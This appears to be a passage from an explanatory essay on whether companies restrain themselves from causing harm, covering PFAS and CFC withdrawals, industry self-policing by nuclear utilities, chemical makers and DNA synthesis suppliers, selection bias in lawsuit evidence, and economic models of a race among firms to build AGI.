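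3M's withdrawal affected PFOS and PFOA differently. 3M had made most of the world's PFOS, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than 85 percent over the next two decades, even though Chinese manufacturers later expanded their production. DuPont, which had bought its PFOA from 3M, opened a plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, in 2002 to make its own. It kept using PFOA in West Virginia for another decade, so 3M's withdrawal made little difference to the people who lived near DuPont's factories.

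3M also kept making other chemicals in the wider fluorinated family known as PFAS, and reformulated Scotchgard with a shorter molecule from that family. In December 2022 it announced that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025, giving up sales of about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly 4 percent of its total. By then thousands of plaintiffs had sued it, and regulators in the United States and Europe were preparing new limits. Six months later 3M agreed to pay American water systems at least $10.3 billion. Outside pressure explains this second withdrawal much better than foresight does, since 3M had known for decades that these chemicals persist.

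### What the two cases have in common

| | DuPont and CFCs, 1988 | 3M, PFOS and PFOA, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| What did it know, and when? | Outside warning in 1974, its own forecast of ozone loss in 1986 | Signs in the public's blood in 1975, deaths of test animals in 1978 |
| What did stopping cost? | About 2% of revenue, partly recoverable from substitutes | About 2% of sales, partly recoverable from substitutes |
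| Did it act before it had to? | Half the cut went beyond the treaty | Yes, but the EPA was ready to act |
| Did the harm fall? | Yes, because the treaty bound other makers | Yes for PFOS, but DuPont replaced the supply of PFOA |

Both companies gave up a small part of their revenue, had or could develop other products to sell, and acted under regulatory pressure. Each was also the largest producer of its chemical, so smaller rivals could not immediately replace its output.

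A small stake and a possible substitute cannot have been enough to make DuPont give up CFCs. CFCs were a minor part of its business throughout the years it fought controls, and it had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s. DuPont also declined to burn the PFOA in its exhaust, though doing so would have cost it little. In 1984 no regulator was close to restricting PFOA, whereas by 1986 the EPA was openly calling for deep cuts in CFCs.

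## When have whole industries policed themselves?

3M's withdrawal did little for DuPont's neighbours because DuPont was free to make its own PFOA. Governments avoided that problem with CFCs by agreeing a treaty, but companies can also try to bind one another. The cigarette makers did so to keep quiet about a danger. American nuclear utilities began trying to reduce danger this way in 1979, followed by chemical manufacturers in 1989 and companies that make DNA to order in the 2000s.

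### The nuclear utilities

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, although no law required it, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade every plant.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced operators on loan from other utilities, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also accredits training, analyses mishaps so that other plants can learn from them, and helps struggling plants, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's inspector. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) explains that INPO collects performance data between visits, which managers can use to compare their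 reactors with the rest of the industry.

INPO keeps its grades secret from the public, but once a year, in a closed session, it shows utilities' chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst (Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives have to attend the meeting on plant evaluations. It also quotes Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, as saying that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station and knew less about two of its coal units. At DuPont, by contrast, important findings about PFOA had stayed in separate parts of the company.

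The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why competent nuclear utilities cared about the incompetent ones. An accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, so each owner was a hostage of the others. Suppose there are 50 owners, and an accident costs the plant's owner 100 and each of the other 49 owners 10. A precaution that costs 8 and lowers the chance of an accident by five percentage points saves the plant's owner only 5 on average, so that owner won't pay for it. But it saves the 50 owners 29.5 in total, so the others have good reason to insist on it. The precaution is worthwhile to the industry even without counting the losses of people who live near the plant.

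Reactor owners also share liability for accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a commentator critical of the NRC's inspectors, believes that the utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them aware of this shared liability. He adds that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates, grades and pressure from other companies among the ways INPO holds its members to account.

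The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-policing body, cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had pressed the utility for years to improve its management, but the utility replaced its leaders only after the shutdown. This suggests that peer pressure worked better when a regulator was ready to act.

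### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American reactors ran at less than 60 percent of capacity around 1980. In Ellis's figures for 2007 to 2014, the typical reactor was available to produce about 91 percent of its maximum output. These figures measure reliability, which goes along with safety to some extent because a well-run plant breaks down less. But utilities also had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running.

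Every US nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the effect of membership is hard to separate from the effect of those rules.

Meltdowns are too rare to settle the question. About 100 American reactors have run for more than 45 years, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years, without another one. Even if the true rate were one meltdown in 1,500 reactor-years, which for 100 reactors means one every 15 years on average, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The record is encouraging, but it does not prove that the risk is tiny.

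Both INPO and the NRC missed at least one alarming problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO's independence is also limited, since its board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities when the NRC described it. Because the grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether those executives are strict with one another.

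Even so, the evidence for INPO is better than for most voluntary programmes. Staff from competing companies inspect every plant, poor grades cost money, and the industry's operating record improved greatly.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. Members had to adopt the codes, but for years the association didn't punish companies that ignored them or require outside audits. Nash, who studied such codes, found that trade associations imposed them only in industries that the public distrusted or considered unsafe.

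King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme on about 1,500 companies. They compared the emissions each plant must report to the government with those of similar-sized plants in the same industry. Members improved on emissions more slowly than non-members.

The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Yosie, who spoke for the programme, replied that the association had since replaced its old codes with a modern management system.

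Such a comparison can mislead if companies with harder pollution problems were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, factors that help predict whether a company will join but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of that decline.

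The exact figure depends on whether those factors had no separate effect on pollution, which nobody can fully prove. Economists also disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them effective, but put both evaluations of Responsible Care among those that found them "counter-productive at worst".

In a separate study with a more favourable result, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that accidents were less common at members' plants than at comparable ones. A plausible explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and makes the news, while neighbours may never notice steady emissions.

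### Why would a polluter join?

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems with voluntary programmes. Bad performers may be keener to join than good ones (adverse selection), members may relax once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies may enjoy the industry's better reputation without doing any of the work (free riding).

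A simple example illustrates adverse selection. Suppose an industry association charges dues of 1. Membership brings goodwill worth 5 to a dirty company with an image problem, but only 1 to a clean company that people already trust. The clean company already meets the association's code, while the dirty one would have to spend 8 to comply. If the association starts expelling members who break the code, membership becomes better evidence of good conduct, and the goodwill rises in value to 3 for the clean company.

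| | Dirty company's gain from joining | Clean company's gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| The association expels members who break the code | 5 − 1 − 8 = −4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

If nobody checks what members do, a dirty company joins and changes nothing. It may even pollute more than it would have as a non-member, if regulators or neighbours leave it alone because it is a member.

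Expulsion solves only part of the problem, because the dirty company can stay out and keep polluting. It will clean up only if it would lose more than 4 by staying out. A chemical company outside Responsible Care lost the use of a logo and the services of a trade association, but a nuclear utility outside INPO would struggle to insure its plant.

In 2005 the chemical industry began requiring every participant in its programme to be independently certified (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). Both evaluations of pollution cover earlier years, so they are poor evidence about the current programme.

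### Companies that make DNA to order

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA for research on subjects such as vaccines and crops. Someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus and cause a pandemic, which would be a catastrophic externality. Many suppliers therefore screen orders by checking whether the requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

The gene synthesis industry took several attempts to agree on how to screen orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, which lapsed because it relied on volunteers. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a less thorough check that was cheaper and faster than the usual method because it involved no human experts. Critics objected, and the companies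 dropped the proposal within months, though no law required them to. That November they and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose rules did require experts to review suspicious orders.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) reports that the consortium now has 36 members with about 80 percent of the world market. Some are in countries with no screening rules, such as GenScript, headquartered in China. These companies restrain themselves by accepting a cost that no law imposes on them.

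But more than four in five of the world's roughly 200 gene-synthesis companies are outside the consortium, though some of these screen anyway. A malicious buyer can choose a small supplier, so the share of companies that screen matters more than their share of sales. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports a model in which screening brings little security until more than half of suppliers do it, and proposes a target of 80 percent.

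Membership does not guarantee good screening either. Berman notes that tests have found lapses among members, and the consortium has no formal way to hold them to account.

### What screening costs, and who avoids paying

Free software can check sequences, so most of the expense comes from checking customers. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* quotes an earlier estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order, which is lower than the human reviewer's cost, probably because few orders need a close look.

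These sums are small, but *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that a company that screens can also lose customers who want DNA quickly and without questions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) concludes that the voluntary system favours companies that don't pay for screening.

Those DNA suppliers have had little reason to fear the consequences. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if someone did, investigators might not be able to trace the DNA to its maker. Unlike the operator of a reactor that melts down, a supplier can hope that nobody will ever connect it with the disaster.

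Screening seems well worth its cost to society. An analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, cited by the Institute for Progress, estimated that every £1 spent on compulsory screening in Britain would save £3.50 by helping to prevent pandemics. But as with the factory's filter, the supplier pays while other people receive nearly all of the benefit.

### The rules in 2026

Companies that already screen orders for synthetic DNA want the law to require all suppliers to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 open letter in which leaders of suppliers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies asked the US Congress to make screening compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it. Such a law would benefit these suppliers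 because their cheaper rivals would also have to pay for screening. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that it could also entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily. But these suppliers had already adopted the safeguard they wanted the law to require, unlike DuPont when it asked for a treaty on CFCs.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that relies on the government's spending power. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which will have to screen every order above a minimum length. A government agency will test how well the screening works. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding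 for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Berman cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds, so most suppliers will have a strong reason to comply. One German supplier told the Institute for Progress that it had also adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. But a company that sells only to privately funded buyers can still decline to screen.

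Two bipartisan bills would close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. The House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law by early December.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring everyone who sells such DNA in the European Union to check customers and refuse suspicious orders. Mehta and Hopkins report that companies could face fines of up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, and that adoption is likely in 2027. Individual governments hesitate to act first for much the same reason companies do. California's governor vetoed an earlier state mandate partly because it would have put local suppliers at a disadvantage.

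### Why the nuclear utilities did better

| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies before 2005 | Gene-synthesis companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Yes, through public reaction and shared liability | After a disaster, but rarely through routine pollution | Probably after an attack, but none is known |
| Can they see how well each one performs? | Yes, through inspections and rankings | Barely | Only through occasional tests |
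| Who takes part? | Every US nuclear utility | Over a hundred companies, with many more outside | 36 of roughly 200 suppliers, plus some non-members that screen |
| What happens to a company that falls short? | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, possibly closure by the NRC | Very little | Very little, until the US policy takes effect |

Andrew King reviews such programmes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* and finds that effective ones have outside pressure to discipline members, such as the threat of regulation, and an impartial check on compliance. INPO has the pressure, and its checks are rigorous though hardly independent. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but Bhopal suggests that a shared reputation is not enough, because it gave chemical companies a reason to write codes but not to enforce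 them.

A small group whose members can watch one another can enforce any agreement that serves its interests, as the cigarette makers did when they agreed not to compete on health. The nuclear plant operators in INPO were also few and able to watch one another, and they used this to improve safety because a meltdown would have been sudden, public and expensive for all of them. Slow harm that nobody could trace to a company would not have given them the same motive.

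The utilities also had the advantage that most of them were local monopolies in 1979. The state regulated their prices, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose its customers to a cheaper plant. A DNA supplier, by contrast, can lose an order to a less careful competitor the same day.

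## Are the well-known cases a fair sample?

DuPont's papers on PFOA and much of the evidence against the cigarette makers became public because someone sued. Lawsuits usually require a victim, so a company that did serious harm is much more likely to have its files opened than one that stopped in time. Anyone who studies only the opened files will find mostly companies that failed to restrain themselves, even if such companies are rare.

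Companies sometimes stop in time, as DuPont did with a toxic solvent it had hoped would replace a CFC. Few outsiders might have heard of the decision if the search for CFC substitutes had not drawn worldwide attention.

### How lawsuits select the evidence

Suppose 1,000 companies each learn that one of their products is likely to do serious harm. 900 hold back and 100 carry on. Victims later sue 45 of the companies that carried on, and five that held back but whose products had already injured some people.

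| | Held back | Carried on | Share that carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, so the papers are public | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| No lawsuit | 895 | 55 | 6% |
| All companies | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Nine in ten companies held back, but a historian who read every court file would conclude that nine in ten ignored the danger.

The size of the error depends on how much more likely a lawsuit is when a company carries on. In the example, the chance is 45 percent for companies that carried on and about 0.6 percent for those that held back, or 81 times as high. The odds of carrying on, meaning the number that did so divided by the number that held back, are

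odds in the court files = odds among all companies × 81

which gives 100/900 × 81 = 9, or nine to one. If a lawsuit were only nine times as likely, the same court files would mean that half of all companies had carried on. If it were equally likely either way, the true share would be 90 percent. Without knowing this ratio, nobody can work back from the court files to the true share.

Some restraint is visible, because companies like to advertise good conduct. DuPont announced its withdrawal from CFCs, and 3M announced its withdrawal from PFOS. But a company that says it dropped a product because the product was dangerous may invite legal claims from people who have already used it. A company that never put the product on sale has little to announce.

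### Harm that nobody discovered

The example also includes 55 companies that carried on and escaped a lawsuit. Dividing the number of known offenders by the number of companies would give 4.5 percent, less than half the true share. A list of known scandals therefore leaves out many failures, while court files make failure look more common than it is. The missing offenders may also be unusual. For example, they may have kept fewer records or caused illnesses so common that nobody looked for a culprit.

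Undetected financial fraud is hard to count, but Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, devised a way to estimate it. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of large US public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look hard for old frauds. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar scandals. Dyck and colleagues compared how often frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

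Suppose there are 100 former Andersen clients and 100 other companies, and ten in each group are committing fraud. Investigators expose nine of the frauds at the former clients but only three at the other companies. Dividing three by nine gives an estimated normal detection rate of 33%, but the true rate is 30%, because even the intense scrutiny of the former clients missed one fraud. The method therefore tends to overstate the share of fraud that is detected, as long as Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, it could understate that share. Earlier accounting research had found no such difference.

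The estimated detection rate ranged from 29 percent, for frauds that auditors exposed, to 52 percent, for cases in which the US financial regulator took action. Dyck and colleagues settle on 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 24 to 45). They infer that about 10 percent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval, 7 to 14 percent). In a 2014 draft, they estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies committed fraud.

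The definition of misconduct matters even more than these revisions. Counting every accounting violation except clerical errors raises the yearly share from 10 to 41 percent. *Fraud Power Laws* cites estimates of 10 to 22 percent for misreporting. The 10 percent figure also includes alleged fraud, because the companies settled these cases before any court ruled on their intentions.

Deceiving investors is different from poisoning neighbours, though a company can do both. In one dataset that Dyck and colleagues used, 35 percent of the securities cases involved a company that had failed to tell investors about some other breach of the law, such as price-fixing. But investors are better protected, because specialist lawyers file suit whenever a large company's share price drops sharply, and search its reports for false statements. Nobody routinely investigates companies this way when kidney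 cancer becomes more common in a small town. The detection rate for slow harm to strangers could therefore be well below a third. But a chemical that stays in people's blood can be evidence against a company decades later.

Companies sent the EPA 11,000 reports on chemicals under its 1991 amnesty, four times as many as they had sent in the previous fifteen years. If all the late reports concerned dangers the companies had known about for some time, they had previously reported only roughly a fifth of what they knew. The real share may be higher, because some companies probably sent in trivial findings to be safe.

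If a third of the companies that carry on are eventually sued, the 45 sued companies in the example imply 135 offenders rather than 100. That would be 13.5 percent of the total, but the total of 1,000 is invented. Research on detection can help estimate how many companies concealed a danger, but not how many saw one and stopped.

### Wider collections of cases

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two large collections of case studies on early warnings. The first, from 2001, has 14. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), has 20, according to the Nature Institute. The editors chose the topics with help from an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that studies occupational and environmental health. They asked specialists to write the chapters, which other experts then reviewed.

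Nine chapters in the second volume cover health hazards that people acted on too late, including leaded petrol, vinyl chloride and mercury poisoning at Minamata, Japan. The European Environment Agency finds that in these cases there was more than enough evidence for much earlier action, and that businesses were slow and sometimes obstructive. These cases are evidence that the pattern extends beyond a few American companies.

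*Late Lessons from Early Warnings* is poor evidence of how often people ignore warnings, because its editors were mainly looking for cases where people had ignored them. All 14 cases in the first volume were of this kind. The second volume is a little more varied. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, counts five stories in it that illustrate the benefits of responding quickly.

Studies of whole industries, such as the two evaluations of Responsible Care, avoid this problem because they don't start from a scandal. But emissions figures don't show what a plant's managers knew. Researchers tend to have either internal papers from a few companies or measurements from thousands.

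A fairer sample would start with warnings rather than disasters. Researchers could, for example, draw a few hundred of the EPA's 11,000 reports at random and find out what each company did next. They would still miss the dangers that companies never reported.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Lawsuits also leave out the warnings that proved wrong, because no one is harmed when an executive ignores a false warning. If nine warnings in ten were false, ignoring a true one would have looked much more reasonable at the time than it does now, which would be a reason to judge the executives who did so less harshly.

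The editors of the 2001 volume asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, and received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions:

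1. Regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk.
2. Later science gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist.

Only four cases met both criteria. American officials required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, were reluctant to allow food irradiation, and had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a blight returned, which it did not. In 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some people died as a result of the programme.

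About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and scientists had not settled another third. Most of the rest were either scares that no regulator had acted on, such as the claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism, or cases in which critics had considered only part of the risk. The small number of false alarms is striking because critics of regulation had picked most of the cases.

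Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the original version of the review classed some risks as real without evidence of harm. One of these classifications relied on an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on how the unsettled cases turn out. If about 29 cases were real risks and 29 are unsettled, false alarms make up 4 of the 33 settled cases, or 12 percent. If every unsettled case proved to be a false alarm, the share would rise to 33 of 62, or 53 percent.

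The review is also limited as evidence about corporate restraint because it counts only government action. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that companies sometimes stop an activity because they fear liability, but they leave out these voluntary withdrawals, which are also missing from the court files.

The possibility of a false alarm is a weak excuse for DuPont or Exxon, because their managers had research on the danger from their own scientists, not just an outsider's warning.

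### Why do economists disagree?

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls leading economists. In its 2022 survey of finance specialists, 47 percent disagreed and 30 percent agreed that running companies to maximize shareholder value "creates significant negative externalities for workers and communities".

In 2019 the center, then called the Initiative on Global Markets, had put the same statement to a broader panel of American economists. According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, that poll followed a declaration by 181 chief executives that they were committed to workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. In the Kent Clark Center's record of the poll, 18 economists agreed, seven disagreed and 12 were uncertain. Most of those who took a side therefore agreed, whereas most of the finance specialists who took a side in the later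 poll disagreed. Finance specialists may think better of shareholder value than other economists do, though opinions could also have changed in the three years between the polls.

Some of the disagreement is about what the statement means. In 2019 Darrell Duffie of Stanford agreed with it, commenting that "this is the point of regulation". Robert Shimer of the University of Chicago disagreed, because enforcing regulation can deal with the harm. Both were relying on the law to restrain companies. Gregor Matvos of Northwestern University wrote in 2022 that a profit-maximizing company will pollute if environmental regulation is poor, but not if it is effective. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to the word "externality", because workers deal with their employers voluntarily.

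Others trusted companies' self-interest. Richard Schmalensee of MIT wrote in 2019 that a company must avoid the consequences of harming workers or communities to maximize its value in the long run. In 2022 Douglas Diamond of the University of Chicago called corporate reputation and shareholder governance sufficient. A vote against the statement could therefore express trust in companies or, like Shimer's, trust in regulators.

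### What can a few cases establish?

In a related poll by the Kent Clark Center, Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago wrote that evil conduct is usually bad for shareholders too, and that the question is "how often and important are the exceptions". Case studies cannot measure how often exceptions occur, but they can show that some do and how they come about. DuPont's case is enough to show that lawsuits, regulators and reputation together do not always restrain a rich and respected company.

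Internal papers can also show what managers believed at the time, which data on thousands of plants can't reveal.

A case study can also suggest rules for others to test on larger samples. Shapira and Zingales conclude from DuPont's experience that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. Other researchers have since tested their suggestion that large companies can deflect blame by spinning off their polluting businesses.

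Nobody knows the true rate of restraint, and this matters more when the potential harm is larger. If nine factory owners in ten install a filter, most neighbours are safe. But suppose any one of five companies could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing to hold back. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one company fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

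## Can a firm hold back while its rivals do not?

The 41 percent chance that at least one of five companies fails to hold back was calculated as if each decides independently. But competitors look at what the others are doing before deciding how careful they can be without falling behind.

Companies that say they would lose ground by slowing down alone often add that slowing down would achieve nothing, because a rival would go ahead anyway. Economists and philosophers have examined both claims for AI, mostly by modelling a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most mental work at least as well as people.

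### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms are racing to build a dangerous technology. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If there is a disaster, neither firm gets the prize and each loses D, whichever of them caused it. Each firm can go slow or fast.

| | Chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slow | 50% each | 5% |
| One goes fast | 80% for the fast firm, 20% for the slow one | 15% |
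| Both go fast | 50% each | 25% |

A firm's expected payoff is

(1 − risk) × chance of winning × 100 − risk × D

If both firms go slow, each firm's expected payoff is 0.95 × 50 − 0.05D, or 47.5 − 0.05D. The same calculation gives a firm's expected payoff in the other cases.

| | Its rival goes slow | Its rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slow | 47.5 − 0.05D | 17 − 0.15D |
| It goes fast | 68 − 0.15D | 37.5 − 0.25D |

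Going fast rather than slow changes the firm's payoff by 20.5 − 0.10D, whether its rival goes slow or fast. This is a gain whenever D is below 205, so both firms go fast. Yet each would be better off if both went slow, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

When both firms race, each expects a payoff of 37.5 − 0.25D, which is a loss if D is above 150. When D is between 150 and 205, they race even though they expect a loss. If D is 180, for example, each expects to lose 7.5 by racing but would expect to gain 38.5 if both went slow. A firm that slowed down alone would expect to lose 10, and one that left the race altogether would expect to lose 27 if its rival still ran a 15 percent risk of disaster.

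If D is above 205, both firms go slow without needing a promise from each other. But D includes only the firm's own losses from a disaster, not the harm to everyone else. Shareholders' losses are limited, so in a firm run purely for them, D can exceed 205 only if the firm is already worth more than twice the prize. D could also exceed 205 if the firm's leaders count other losses, such as their own lives.

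### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For each team, its own success is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

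Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But if the team wins, which happens one time in n, it is also more likely by ε to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

When μ and enmity (e) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 percent. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero, because neither team minds losing enough to risk a disaster.

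Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, whether or not it also learns its rival's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader takes more risks if it knows its rival is close behind.

In the model, however, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do, so we can't learn from it whether competitors who watch one another could slow down together.

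### What happens when more firms join

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) start from the fact that each firm must divide limited money and computing power between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays AGI.

They find that if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger part of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Part of the reason is that extra speed improves a firm's chance of winning proportionally more when it has more rivals. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms becomes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, an improvement of about a twentieth. If one of ten equal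 firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, an improvement of about an eleventh.

There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. If there are more firms than that, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The two firms in the example above also race despite a negative expected value when D is between 150 and 205.

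Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the same critical number. Extra resources can lower the chance of doom when there are few firms, because firms spend some of them on safety, but raise it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire when there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A cautious public project could also help, by giving the world a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care.

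The model may also explain why some AI leaders spend billions on development while asking for regulation, in effect offering to hold back if their rivals must too. Bueno de Mesquita points out that they need not be public-spirited to ask for this, because rules that bind every firm relieve each one of the pressure to neglect safety.

Economic models differ on whether adding competitors always increases the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each push an unsafe activity further without knowing the level at which it will threaten them all. The danger came from having a second competitor, and any further ones made the players less reckless. Polborn is also one of the three economists behind the 2026 model, so the difference comes from how each model represents the danger. A policy of merging AI companies until only a few are left would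 rest on weak evidence, though both models suggest that one firm would be safer than two.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, makes a more surprising claim, that a disaster shared by everyone deters nobody, however large it is. Suppose the prize is V, deploying AGI costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

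Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80 percent and D is 500. The leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so each firm would be better off by 70 if it led. If D doubles to 1,000, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, and the difference is still 70. D lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it does not affect the difference between them. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

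The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which firms deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. It runs from 12.5 to 137.5 when the severity of the disaster, D, is 500, and extends to 262.5 when D is 1,000. Firms therefore race at a loss over a wider range of prizes when the disaster is worse, rather than being deterred. For the same reason, Tan expects that fear after a smaller accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change what the winner gains or pays.

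Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a firm believes that its own AI would be safe with probability 80 percent and its rival's with probability 70 percent. Winning would then lower the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth another 50 to the firm when D is 500. The more the firm fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to win. If each firm believes its own AI would be safer, both speed up, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

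The cancellation depends on an assumption about what happens when a firm waits. Tan compares deploying AGI now with letting the rival deploy it now, at the same level of risk. But Tan also assumes that AI gets safer the longer people study it:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here e is the constant, about 2.718, τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast the research reduces the risk of disaster. If λ is 0.2 a year, the risk is 37 percent after five years and 14 percent after ten. If both firms waited the extra five years, D would matter a lot.

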